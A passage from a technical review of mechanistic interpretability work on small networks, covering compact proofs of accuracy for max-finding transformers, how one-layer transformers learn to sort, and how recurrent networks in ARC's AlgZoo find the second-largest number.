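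This calculation idealises the copying and uses an average step of 1.236, taken over models and numbers. A model in which 41 scored only 1.0 above 40 would get the first list wrong. The models also have position embeddings for only four elements, so they could not take the fifth. But the calculation shows that the learned procedure depends on the size of the gaps. It works because different integers are always at least 1 apart and because the largest number in a list of four has at most three competitors. Hard lists are also rare. Only 252 of the 16.8 million lists are as hard as (41, 40, 40, 40), and a training set would contain about six of them.

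### Using proofs to measure an explanation

Tables and ablations show that the description is roughly right. Gross and colleagues used proofs to find out how much of the models' behaviour it accounts for.

Each proof shows that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. It combines a program that computes b from the weights with an argument that b is a lower bound whatever the weights are. The argument is short and the same for every model, so the program's running time serves as the proof's length. (The argument assumes real-number arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left computer rounding errors to future work.) A good explanation should allow a short proof to give a bound close to the true accuracy.

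A program that always returns 0 is valid but useless, while one that runs the model on every list can return the exact accuracy. In an interview with Filan (2025) on episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, Gross pointed out that any point on the line between these two extremes can be reached without understanding the model. For example, running the model on half the lists can prove an accuracy of up to 50%. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that does better than this line.

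Such a proof resembles a worst-case ablation of everything the explanation leaves out. It has to allow for whatever values of the unexplained part would reduce the model's performance most, whereas an ordinary ablation sets that part to zero or an average.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the program. The bounds below are averages over the 151 models. The unexplained dimensions are the numbers a reader would still have to look up after accepting the explanation.

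| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 0.999 |
| Cubic: check triples of numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic: check pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified score table | 2²² | 2¹² | 0.675 |
| Sub-cubic, without computing the score table | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 0.316 |

Brute force treats the model as a lookup table with 64 logits for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof replaces that table with five tables for the head's scores, its copying and the direct path. Together they have 12,800 entries, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

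The cubic proof works because attention takes a weighted average. Consider the list (7, 3, 9, 5) and some wrong answer. The model prefers 9 to the wrong answer when the difference between their two logits is negative. Multiplying this difference by the denominator of the softmax, which is always positive, turns it into a sum with one term for each element. Leaving aside the small effects of position,

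$$T_7 + T_3 + T_9 + T_5 = \tfrac12\big[(2T_7 + T_9 + T_5) + (2T_3 + T_9 + T_5)\big]$$

The two sums on the right belong to the lists (7, 7, 9, 5) and (3, 3, 9, 5). If the model gets both right, both sums are negative for every wrong answer, so their average is negative and the model must also get (7, 3, 9, 5) right. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. It handles position by assuming the worst order. This cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

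Gross told Filan that this step requires knowing only that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token. It doesn't use the fact that scores rise steadily with the number.

The sub-cubic proofs do use the gap between the maximum and the other numbers. They can't check every triple, so they examine pairs of numbers and assume the worst when they combine the results. A number far below the maximum gets so little attention that the program can assume the worst about what the head copies from it. When another number is too close to the maximum, the program counts the list as wrong, which lowers the accuracy it can prove. If it required a gap of at least 5, for example, only (60/64)⁴ ≈ 77% of lists would qualify, so the accuracy bound would lose about 23 percentage points before any other source of error.

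Assuming the worst about two parts separately can also combine cases that never occur together. Suppose two parts of the model depend on the same number, and one contributes 0 when the other contributes 10, and vice versa. The total is always 10, but the two minima add up to 0. Gross and colleagues had observed that some parts of the model hardly vary with one of their inputs, so they could move the average of such a part into the other part before taking the minima. In this example, that gives the correct total of 10. This step raised the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 in about the same time.

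They also compared models while keeping the type of proof fixed. Some proofs approximate the score table by its one dominant pattern, which is more accurate for some models than for others. The bound tended to be tighter when the ratio of the table's largest singular value to its second largest was higher. For one group of proofs, this ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. A more faithful description therefore gave a better guarantee at the same proof length, as it should if the guarantee is used to measure understanding.

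### Why small unexplained errors compound

The dominant pattern accounts for almost the whole score table, and the remainder does no visible harm on real lists. Proving this with little computation is difficult. The score table is the product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Multiplying them out shows directly that the remainder is small, but the computation required grows with the square of the vocabulary size, so the shortest proofs have to avoid it.

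Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately and then bounding the worst way the leftovers could combine. This error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each entry of the product is a sum over 32³ paths, because each of the three multiplications sums over 32 dimensions. If the leftovers have random signs, most of the terms cancel and the sum grows like the square root of the number of paths. The worst case, where all the signs agree, grows in proportion to the number of paths, so it is √(32³) ≈ 181 times the typical case. Bounding the leftovers more carefully brought the guaranteed accuracy back up to 0.316, still without multiplying the matrices out.

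Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless noise. They suspect that often the only short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer is that random numbers tend to cancel. If so, it will be harder to prove things about larger models, even when people understand them well. Gross added in the interview that nonlinear functions between the matrices make proofs much harder, because a proof then has to cover all the ways those functions might respond.

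### Whether weak bounds count against the explanation

The shortest proofs use the most understanding of the mechanism but have the worst bounds. They guarantee only 30% to 70% accuracy for models that are right 99.9% of the time, so a sceptic could reasonably question how well the mechanism is understood.

Gross and colleagues give two answers. The first is that the comparison mixes proofs of different lengths. Among proofs of the same type, more faithful descriptions lead to tighter bounds. But shorter proofs compress the model more, which weakens the bound however good the explanation is, unless the model can be compressed without loss. The second answer is that weak bounds do reveal gaps in understanding, which should shrink as interpretability improves.

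I find the first answer convincing as far as it goes.

Bounds fall as proofs get shorter, but it is hard to test whether a weak bound reflects a gap in understanding, because the worst-case method can also weaken it. For example, removing position's contribution to the scores left accuracy unchanged, yet a proof must still account for the input order in which that contribution does the most harm. A low bound therefore can't distinguish a poor explanation from a good explanation of noisy weights, but a high bound is better evidence of a good explanation because the proof rules out luck.

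The lost accuracy shows that the weights contain more than the algorithm. A network that only attended to the largest number and copied it could be compressed without loss. The trained models carry out that procedure, but they also make many small contributions that have no short description, and the proofs must account for each one.

Gross and colleagues could see that the OV circuit copies numbers, but they did not know how it copies 64 of them through only 32 dimensions. They found no way to verify the copying with less computation than multiplying the matrices out, so none of their proofs grows more slowly than the square of the vocabulary size. They also acknowledge that writing the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights about the models.

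The advantage over brute force is much greater for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained further models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers and reused the same proofs. The cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, in under two minutes. The models' true accuracy, estimated from sampled lists, is about 99.5%. For lists of 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. Each model was trained on lists of a single length, so these results show that the proofs extend to longer lists, not that one model can handle lengths it wasn't trained on.

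### Later work on compact proofs

Researchers have since applied the method to other tasks. *Compact Proofs* did not cover MLPs, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzes one in a model that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after a division. It interprets the MLP as approximating an integral by a sum over its neurons, which gives useful bounds on the MLP's output for all inputs, in time proportional to the number of parameters. Gross told Filan that the techniques for bounding matrix errors carried over unchanged from the Max-of-K models to this work and to a study of group operations, a family of tasks from algebra.

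Someone had to study the model and write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a separately trained network that rewrites the activations of many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows each feature through the model separately and counts any interaction between features as an error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the errors were too large for a meaningful bound on the whole model, although the bounds within individual MLP layers were informative. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. Training for provability may therefore help, but this method cannot yet produce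 a useful proof for a complete language model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers but does not offer global guarantees. It certifies properties of attention within a bounded neighbourhood of one input, for example that the k positions with the most attention stay the same. Such a certificate could establish that a head's selection is stable near a given list, but not how often the model finds the right number over all lists, which the Max-of-K proofs bound.

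*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats proofs as a general test for explanations of neural networks, because a proof can be used to measure accuracy and simplicity together. ARC, which funded the Max-of-K work, is more doubtful. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and proposes heuristic explanations instead. Gross thinks researchers could combine the approaches by proving what they can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or other probabilistic estimates for the noise. In the Max-of-K models, that would mean proving that the scores rise with the number and estimating, from a sample of entries, that the rest of the score table stays small.

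## How one-layer models trained to sort pick the next number

A model trained to find the maximum computes one order statistic, while a model trained to sort has to compute all of them. If it writes the list from smallest to largest, its k-th output is the k-th smallest element. The model can do this by repeated selection, starting with the smallest element. For a list x of distinct numbers with sorted output y,

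$$y_1 = \min_j x_j, \qquad y_{k+1} = \min\{\,x_j : x_j > y_k\,\}$$

At every step after the first, the model must find the smallest element larger than the last one it wrote. Gatmiry and colleagues call this a successor query and note that one attention layer can answer it.

Researchers train such a model on sequences that contain the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list, such as 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8. From the separator onwards, the model has to predict the next token. The loss excludes its earlier predictions because the model has no way to predict the next number in a random list.

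### Attending to the next larger number

In October 2023, Callum McDougall published a trained sorting model as a puzzle in *Mech Interp Challenge: October*. The model has one attention layer with two heads and no MLP. His solution, posted a month later in *Mech Interp Challenge: November*, is that each number in the sorted half attends to the smallest number larger than itself and copies it. The separator attends to the smallest number of all.

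Suppose the model has just output the 3 in the example. The QK circuit's row for 3 has its highest scores just to the right of the diagonal, at 4 and 5, and the scores decrease towards larger numbers. As an illustration, suppose a number that is larger by d scores 12 − d and everything else scores 0. The 5 then scores 10 and the 8 scores 7, while the separator and both copies of the 3 score 0. After softmax, the 5 gets about 95% of the attention and the 8 gets almost all of the rest. The OV circuit's largest entries lie on its diagonal, so each number mostly raises its own logit, and the model outputs 5. At the next step, 8 is the only number larger than 5, so the model outputs 8.

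The model doesn't have to track which numbers it has already written, because none of them is larger than the last one. But the score it gives each candidate has to depend on the last number as well as the candidate. In the models that find the maximum, larger numbers got higher scores almost regardless of the last number. A sorting model has to give the 5 the highest score after a 3, but not after the 5 has been written.

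The rule describes the whole head better than it describes the attention weights. When a list contains three close numbers, such as 20, 21 and 22, McDougall's model often attends more to 22 than to 21 after writing 20, but still answers 21. Vlad K, who submitted the best solution to the puzzle, worked out why. Attending to a number raises its own logit a lot, raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers a little and lowers those of slightly larger ones. As a made-up example, suppose full attention to a number adds 10 to its own logit, adds 4 to the logit of the number just below and subtracts 4 from that of the number just above. With 45% of the attention on 21 and 55% on 22, 21 gets 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7 and 22 gets 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 4 = 3.7. In this example, 21 wins whenever it has more than 30% of the attention and 22 has the rest.

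The model makes mistakes on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers. McDougall attributes these mistakes to the training data, in which such jumps are rare.

Other researchers found the same rule independently. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (Bagiński and Kolly, 2023) had already described attention that favours larger tokens, especially those closest in value to the current one. The pattern was clearest in models with one head, while models with more heads developed more complicated algorithms. The automatic method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* also recovered the rule, from a model with an MLP. In the extracted program, attention favours the smallest tokens larger than the current one, and the MLP keeps only the strongest candidate. When no larger number is left, attention spreads out, and the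 MLP turns this diffuse pattern into the end-of-list token. The method counts as successful only if the program matches the model's answers on at least 90% of test lists. Recovering the rule this way is good evidence for it, because nobody had to look for it in the weights.

### How two heads divide the numbers

Two heads can follow the same rule but apply it to different numbers. In McDougall's model, one head handled numbers from about 28 to 37 and the other handled most of the rest. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies how such a division arises. Its baseline model has the same architecture as McDougall's and sorts lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. There are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten of these numbers, and the training set had only 150,000 lists, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

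Training went through three stages. In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and both OV circuits began to develop a diagonal, meaning both heads were learning to copy. The loss then levelled off while the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally, the heads divided the vocabulary into separate blocks of consecutive numbers, and each head copied only the numbers in its own blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting.

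They tracked the complexity of the model with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Consider all weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of its loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC. If λ is 10, halving ε divides the volume by about a thousand, and if λ is 20, by about a million. A low value means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution counts as simpler. Strictly, the LLC exists only at a local minimum of the loss, which training never quite reaches. Urdshals and Urdshals therefore rely on comparisons between stages instead of the values themselves.

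The LLC rose during the first stage, stayed flat during the second and fell as the heads split the vocabulary. The simplest explanation is that heads with separate ranges make a simpler model than heads with overlapping ones. In an earlier forum report, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals wrote that they had no conclusive evidence for this link. Their later experiments make it more plausible. A one-head model, which can't divide the vocabulary between heads, showed only a slight drop. A model trained on lists with some neighbours swapped never split its vocabulary, and its LLC didn't drop at all. The LLC still dropped without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that could have forced the simplification, although the blocks were less distinct. These models differ in more ways than whether their heads specialise, so the comparisons don't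 isolate the cause.

A different structure appeared when Urdshals and Urdshals removed most lists with wide gaps from the training data, which reduced the mean gap from 4.7 to 2.2. The heads first split the vocabulary as before, but one head's blocks kept shrinking until its OV diagonal was negative for every number. That head then lowered the logit of any number it attended to, while the other head copied numbers across the whole vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy-suppression, after a similar head other researchers had found in the language model GPT-2.

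Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged, but the loss rose slightly and the model's predictions became less certain. The head therefore seems to make correct answers more confident. Earlier work on GPT-2 found evidence that copy-suppression instead reduces overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the suppressing head adjusts confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss, which means raising it in a model that is always right. The GPT-2 head also sits in a later layer than the heads it corrects and can read their output, while the two heads of a one-layer model work in parallel, so the two mechanisms may be less alike than their shared name implies.

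The final structure also depends on the order of the training data. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the baseline model further on the narrow-gap lists, it switched from vocabulary-splitting to copy-suppression. Training the copy-suppressing model on the original lists did not switch it back. They note that a head's blocks can shrink away gradually, but the reverse change cannot happen as smoothly. The copy-suppressing model also has a much lower LLC, which indicates a broader region of good weights, and they expect such a region to be harder to leave.

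### How the gaps in the data shape the heads

When ten numbers drawn from 51 are sorted, neighboring numbers are 52/11 ≈ 4.7 apart on average. Urdshals and Urdshals changed these gaps by varying the list length, varying the vocabulary, removing lists with wide gaps, or building lists from a fixed range of allowed gaps. Most of the resulting two-head models fall into three types, including one in which a single head sorts and the other is practically switched off.

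| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 up to a limit of 6–11 | 4.0–5.1 | 2.0–6.8 | One head sorts |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 up to a limit of 12–19 | 5.1–5.2 | 7.6–10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 up to a limit of 21–27 | 5.2 | 10.8–11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Ten numbers, wide-gap lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One head sorts |
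| Ten numbers, wide-gap lists removed | 2.2–2.4 | 2.2–2.7 | Copy-suppression |
| Ten numbers, wide-gap lists removed | 2.7–3.3 | 3.9–6.3 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| 23 or 25 random numbers | 2.0–2.2 | 1.9–2.3 | One head sorts |
| 4 to 22 random numbers | 2.3–10.7 | 2.6–65.2 | Vocabulary-splitting |

The first three rows are the most informative, because the mean gap stays nearly constant across most of them while the variance grows. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that more varied gaps make a second head more useful. When the gaps are uniform, one head is enough, and weight decay shrinks the other.

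The length of the list or the shape of the gap distribution must matter too, because models trained on lists with almost the same mean gap and variance developed differently. The model trained on random lists of 22 numbers (mean 2.3, variance 2.6) split its vocabulary, whereas the one trained on filtered lists of ten (mean 2.4, variance 2.7) developed copy-suppression. Very small differences in variance separate some types, such as the difference between 10.5 and 10.8. Different seeds sometimes produced different types, and the classification then gives the most common one.

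The mean gap also affects block size. Suppose the list contains 10, 12 and 15 and the model has just written 10. If the same head copies 12 and 15 equally strongly, only the attention scores can put 12 ahead of 15. The margin is the gap of 3 times the slope, which is how much the score falls per unit. Narrower gaps need a steeper slope, and a head can make its slope steeper, relative to the overall size of its weights, by covering smaller blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals therefore predicted that narrower gaps would lead to more and smaller blocks. They found that the product of the mean gap and the slope (normalised by the size of the weights) stayed close to 0.5 as the mean gap varied about tenfold.

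This supports both views of what training produces. The same rule appears at every scale, but the slope is only as steep as typical training lists require. An exact ranking procedure would not depend on the typical gap. Urdshals and Urdshals did not test whether changing a trained model's slope shifts the gaps it handles best, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

The baseline model is also much less reliable where it has little training data. About 0.9% of its steps fall in parts of the score tables far from the diagonal, where the gap between the current number and the next is large. The mean loss in these parts is between 0.30 and 0.62, against 0.02 to 0.04 elsewhere, so the correct number typically gets a probability of 54% to 74% after a large jump and 96% to 98% otherwise. The rule requires scores to fall as the attended number grows, but in these parts they don't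 always do so. This agrees with the mistakes in McDougall's model. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting models, however, the rare and difficult gaps are the small ones.

Across these experiments, the next-larger rule is more stable than its division between heads, which depends mostly on the training set and architecture. In the baseline, the number of blocks varied by at most one between seeds, but Urdshals and Urdshals tried only three seeds. With three heads, two split the vocabulary and the third suppressed copies. With four, one head eventually took over most of the sorting.

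### When numbers repeat

All these models sort lists without repeats. In (3, 5, 5, 8), the number after the first 5 is another 5, but the next-larger rule skips to 8. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that a single attention layer without positional encodings cannot sort lists with duplicates, because it cannot track how many copies it has written. For example, suppose the model has written two 5s while sorting (5, 5, 8), or one 5 while sorting (5, 5, 5, 8). In both cases the input to the layer contains four 5s, one 8 and a separator, and the last token is a 5. The layer must therefore give the same answer in both cases, but the correct next number is 8 for the first list and 5 for the second.

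The task becomes possible with positional encodings. During a bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained three one-layer, one-head models with about 15,000 parameters each. The first learned to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 14 using the next-larger rule. It sorted all 3,003 possible sets correctly, but its attention scores did not quite follow the rule. After a number q, it gave more attention to q itself than to q + 6, even in the nine sets where q + 6 is the correct answer. Qi and Zhong think the model gets these sets right because it saw all nine in training.

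Their second model sorted lists of one to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats. It had no causal mask and produced the whole sorted list at once, so it could not read its earlier outputs. It learned to compute the j-th smallest element directly, by choosing the x that maximises

$$F_j(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\ a_i - x) + \left(j - \tfrac12\right)x$$

where the a_i are the elements of the list. From x to x + 1, this function changes by j − ½ minus the number of elements that are at most x. It therefore rises as long as fewer than j elements are at most x, and falls afterwards, so its peak is at the j-th smallest element. For the third smallest element of (3, 5, 5, 8), its values at x = 4, 5, 6 are 9, 10.5 and 10, and the answer is 5. Repeated numbers simply count twice.

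Qi and Zhong matched each part of the formula to the weights. Attention is nearly uniform over the numbers from 0 to 8, which produces the sum. The 9 gets less attention, but its term is zero for every possible answer. Each number's row in the OV circuit is roughly piecewise linear, with its peak at the number itself. The start token favours larger answers, and attention to it grows with the output position, which supplies the term containing j. For the first output, however, the model seems to select the minimum by attending more to small numbers. Otherwise, as in the histogram construction, attention collects the whole list instead of selecting from it. The model made two errors on a million difficult lists, and in one of them it wrote a 5 that was not in the input.

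The third model also sorted lists with repeats, but it output one number at a time with a causal mask. Its task should have been easier, since its lists always had ten elements and it could attend to its earlier outputs. Yet it sorted only 98.6% of random lists correctly. Given six 8s and four 9s, for example, it output seven 8s and three 9s. The model could have solved this by combining the next-larger rule with position, but Qi and Zhong saw no sign that it was learning to do so.

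Qi and Zhong think, without being certain, that the third model mixes the two methods. Its attention is nearly uniform among the numbers from 0 to 4, as the formula requires, but partly favours larger numbers from 5 to 9, as the next-larger rule requires. The next-larger pattern appeared early in training, and the model later moved only part of the way towards uniform attention. When Qi and Zhong made the query independent of the last number written, a model with the same causal mask reached 100% accuracy. Apparently, the next-larger rule was easy enough to be learned first, and it then interfered with learning a method that handles repeats. A researcher who examined only the larger numbers in the third model's score table would have recognised a familiar algorithm, even though the model miscounts 8s.

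## The case for partial understanding: networks that find the second-largest number

A head that gives higher scores to larger numbers can find the maximum, but no fixed scoring of numbers can find the second largest. In (9, 7, 5) the head would have to score 7 above 5, and in (7, 5, 3) it would have to score 5 above 7. Letting the scores depend on the last number in the list doesn't help, since both lists could end in a 1. A sorting model avoids the problem by using the number it has just written to determine what to exclude. A network that must output the second-largest number immediately has no earlier output to use, so it must either work out which element to exclude, or collect several elements and recover the second largest from the mixture.

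### Reading the runner-up off a mixture

A head that scores each element of (7, 3, 9, 5) by its value gives most of its attention to the 9 and most of the rest to the 7. If the value vectors have equal length and each number has its own direction, the head's output is a sum of four components whose sizes are in the same order as the numbers. A later layer could find the 7 by identifying the second-largest component.

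*Order by Scale* (2025) gives evidence that a transformer can learn to represent the order of items by how heavily it weights each one. Its model, which has attention layers but no MLPs, stores ordered information as a weighted sum of vectors. In a hypothetical case, a model could store the pair (A, B) as 0.7A + 0.3B and (B, A) as 0.3A + 0.7B. Many researchers had expected such models to mark order by direction instead, for example by applying a different matrix to each item.

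A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), tests whether the model uses these sizes to copy a pair of tokens in the right order. The paper applies a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of learned features. One feature tracks how much more the model attends to the first token than to the second (correlation 0.807). Rescaling this feature swapped 49.8% of all outputs and 77.8% of those where the feature was active, which shows that the sizes affect the answer.

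In these experiments, order means which token came first, not which number is larger. Ranking numbers is harder in one respect, because the model's attention weights depend on the gaps between them. In the models trained to find the maximum, the attention score rises by about 1.236 per unit, so a second-largest number 10 below the maximum gets about four millionths as much attention. The mixture is then almost entirely the maximum. A head sharp enough to find the largest number reliably is therefore a poor source for the second largest. A model that extracts the second largest from a mixture would need a head that spreads its attention much more evenly.

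### Carrying two numbers instead of one

The other approach is to track the maximum and the runner-up together. Ong and Veličković (2022), in *Learnable Commutative Monoids for Graph Neural Networks*, explain why tracking one number is not enough, using the mirror-image task of finding the second-smallest number. They studied graph neural networks rather than transformers. These networks combine information from a node's neighbours with an aggregation function, such as a sum or a maximum.

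Suppose that a network splits a list into two halves and summarises each one. To find the minimum, it needs only the minimum of each half. But if the second-smallest numbers of the halves are 7 and 9, the answer is still open: it is 5 for the halves (3, 7) and (5, 9), and 7 for the halves (6, 7) and (8, 9). Each summary has to be a pair, and combining two pairs means keeping the two smallest of four numbers:

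$$(a_1, a_2) \oplus (b_1, b_2) = \text{the two smallest of } a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$$

Each element x starts as the pair (x, ∞). In (7, 3, 9, 5), the first half gives (3, 7), the second half gives (5, 9), and together they give (3, 5), so the second smallest is 5.

A sum can in principle carry enough information to recover this pair, but the decoding function may have to be highly discontinuous and therefore hard to learn. To test how much this matters, Ong and Veličković trained networks on 65,536 collections of one to sixteen integers from 0 to 255, written in binary, and varied only the aggregation function. The accuracies are means over three seeds.

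| Aggregation function | 1–16 numbers | 32 numbers | 200 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 99.6% | 99.8% | 91.2% |
| Learned operation on pairs of vectors, trained to be associative | 99.7% | 99.7% | 82.2% |
| Combination of several fixed functions | 96.1% | 79.4% | 11.0% |
| Maximum | 90.1% | 72.3% | 6.9% |
| Sum | 84.5% | 26.1% | 4.5% |

The networks with a fixed function did moderately well on collections of the sizes they had trained on but failed on larger ones, as the approximation view would predict. The learned functions did much better, though not perfectly. An operation is associative if the grouping of the elements does not change the result, as with the pair operation above. Without a training penalty for violating associativity, accuracy on 200 numbers was far lower (the paper gives both 44% and 29%).

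An attention head computes a weighted average, so it resembles the fixed functions more than the learned ones. But its weights depend on the input, and a transformer can stack several layers, so these failures don't show that a transformer would fail.

### Three small recurrent networks

The most detailed study of trained networks for this task is the one that ARC published with *AlgZoo* in January 2026. Its second-argmax models are recurrent networks, not transformers. With each number they read, they update a vector of hidden neurons, which starts at zero:

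$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h_t + W_{hi}\,x_t)$$

After the network processes the last number, a matrix turns the hidden neurons' activations into one logit per position. The network has to give the highest logit to the position of the second-largest number.

| Hidden neurons | List length | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
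| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

ARC claims to understand the smallest network fully and the middle one more or less fully, but not the largest. These claims rest on an unusual definition, in which explaining a trained network means estimating its loss or accuracy mechanistically, by deducing the number from the weights instead of testing the network on examples. Guessing that a network with ten possible answers is right 10% of the time counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. An estimate has to be close but, unlike the compact proofs for the maximum, doesn't have to guarantee anything.

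There are two ways to judge an estimate. One compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, totals the unexplained coincidences in bits. A check with even odds adds one bit, and a one-in-2,048 coincidence adds eleven. The total includes both the surprising facts used in the explanation and any surprise that remains in the network's actual accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

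### The ten-parameter network

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the smallest network only has to compare its two inputs. ARC found weights that do this perfectly:

$$W_{hi} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{hh} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{oh} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After the first input, one neuron holds the input's positive part and the other holds its negative part. After the second input, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For (7, 3), these are 0 and 4, and the logits are −4 and 4, so the network correctly selects the second position.

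The trained network has the same signs but less regular weights. The difference between its two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are to within about one part in 2,048.

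This mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary slightly away from the line x₀ = x₁. The inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the share of the full circle between the boundary and the line. That share is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

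The surprise adds up to about 40 bits. This includes 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them exceed 1 in magnitude, 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions, and 11 bits for each of the two near-equalities. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible amount of optimisation, since training probably had to push the nearly equal coefficients together.

Checking every region separately works only for very small networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the surprise would soon exceed the information in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates roughly matched those from sampling, and the analysis led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

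### Maxima that leave one number out

The 432-parameter network has far too many regions, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable meaning. The clearest are a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. Writing x for the new input and a prime for a neuron's value after the step, their updates are approximately

$$n_2' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \text{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

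Let m be the largest number so far, or 0 if every number so far was negative, and suppose that n₂ + n₄ = m before the step. After the step, n₂′ = m, and the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b gives n₄′ = max(x, m) − m. Their sum is max(x, m), the new running maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so their sum equals the running maximum at every step. Neuron 2 by itself holds the running maximum from one step earlier.

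Neurons 6 and 7 use the pair as an input and subtract the new number:

$$n_7' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x) = \max(m, x) - x$$
$$n_6' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - x) = \max(n_2, x) - x$$

Neuron 7 therefore compares the new number with the running maximum. Because neuron 2 lags behind, neuron 6 compares the new number with a maximum that leaves out the previous input. Neuron 1 carries this one step further:

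$$n_1' = \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x)$$

The subtracted inputs cancel in n₆ − n₇, so the difference is the leave-one-out maximum minus the running maximum. Adding n₂ + n₄ cancels the running maximum, so only the leave-one-out maximum from the previous step remains. Neuron 1 therefore leaves out the input from two steps ago.

Running these idealised updates on (7, 3, 9, 5) gives:

| After reading | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
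|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At the end, neuron 6 holds 2. Adding back the last input, 5, gives 7, the maximum of the list without the 9. Neuron 1 leaves out the 3, which doesn't change the maximum, so it holds 9 − 5 = 4.

Finding the second-largest number requires excluding the largest, and these features do this by leaving out each element in turn and taking the maximum of the rest. In the example, this gives 9, 9, 7 and 9. The result changes only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. But the four maxima don't show where that number is in the list, because swapping the 7 and the 3 would give the same maxima in the same order. A network that outputs a position must therefore keep more information in its hidden neurons.

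ARC extended the pattern by hand to a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. The floor at zero may explain much of the remaining error, because it hides the second-largest number when at most one number is positive. This happens in about 1.1% of lists of ten normally distributed numbers.

### Why ARC denies that it understands the largest network

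The trained network is still not understood, even though ARC built a more accurate one by hand. The hand-built network is larger, with 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to the ones it had designed. Five trained neurons have the simple connections described above, but most of the other eleven are densely connected. The derivation also treats weights as exactly 1, −1 or 0 when they are only close to these values, and the resulting errors grow as one neuron's description builds on another's.

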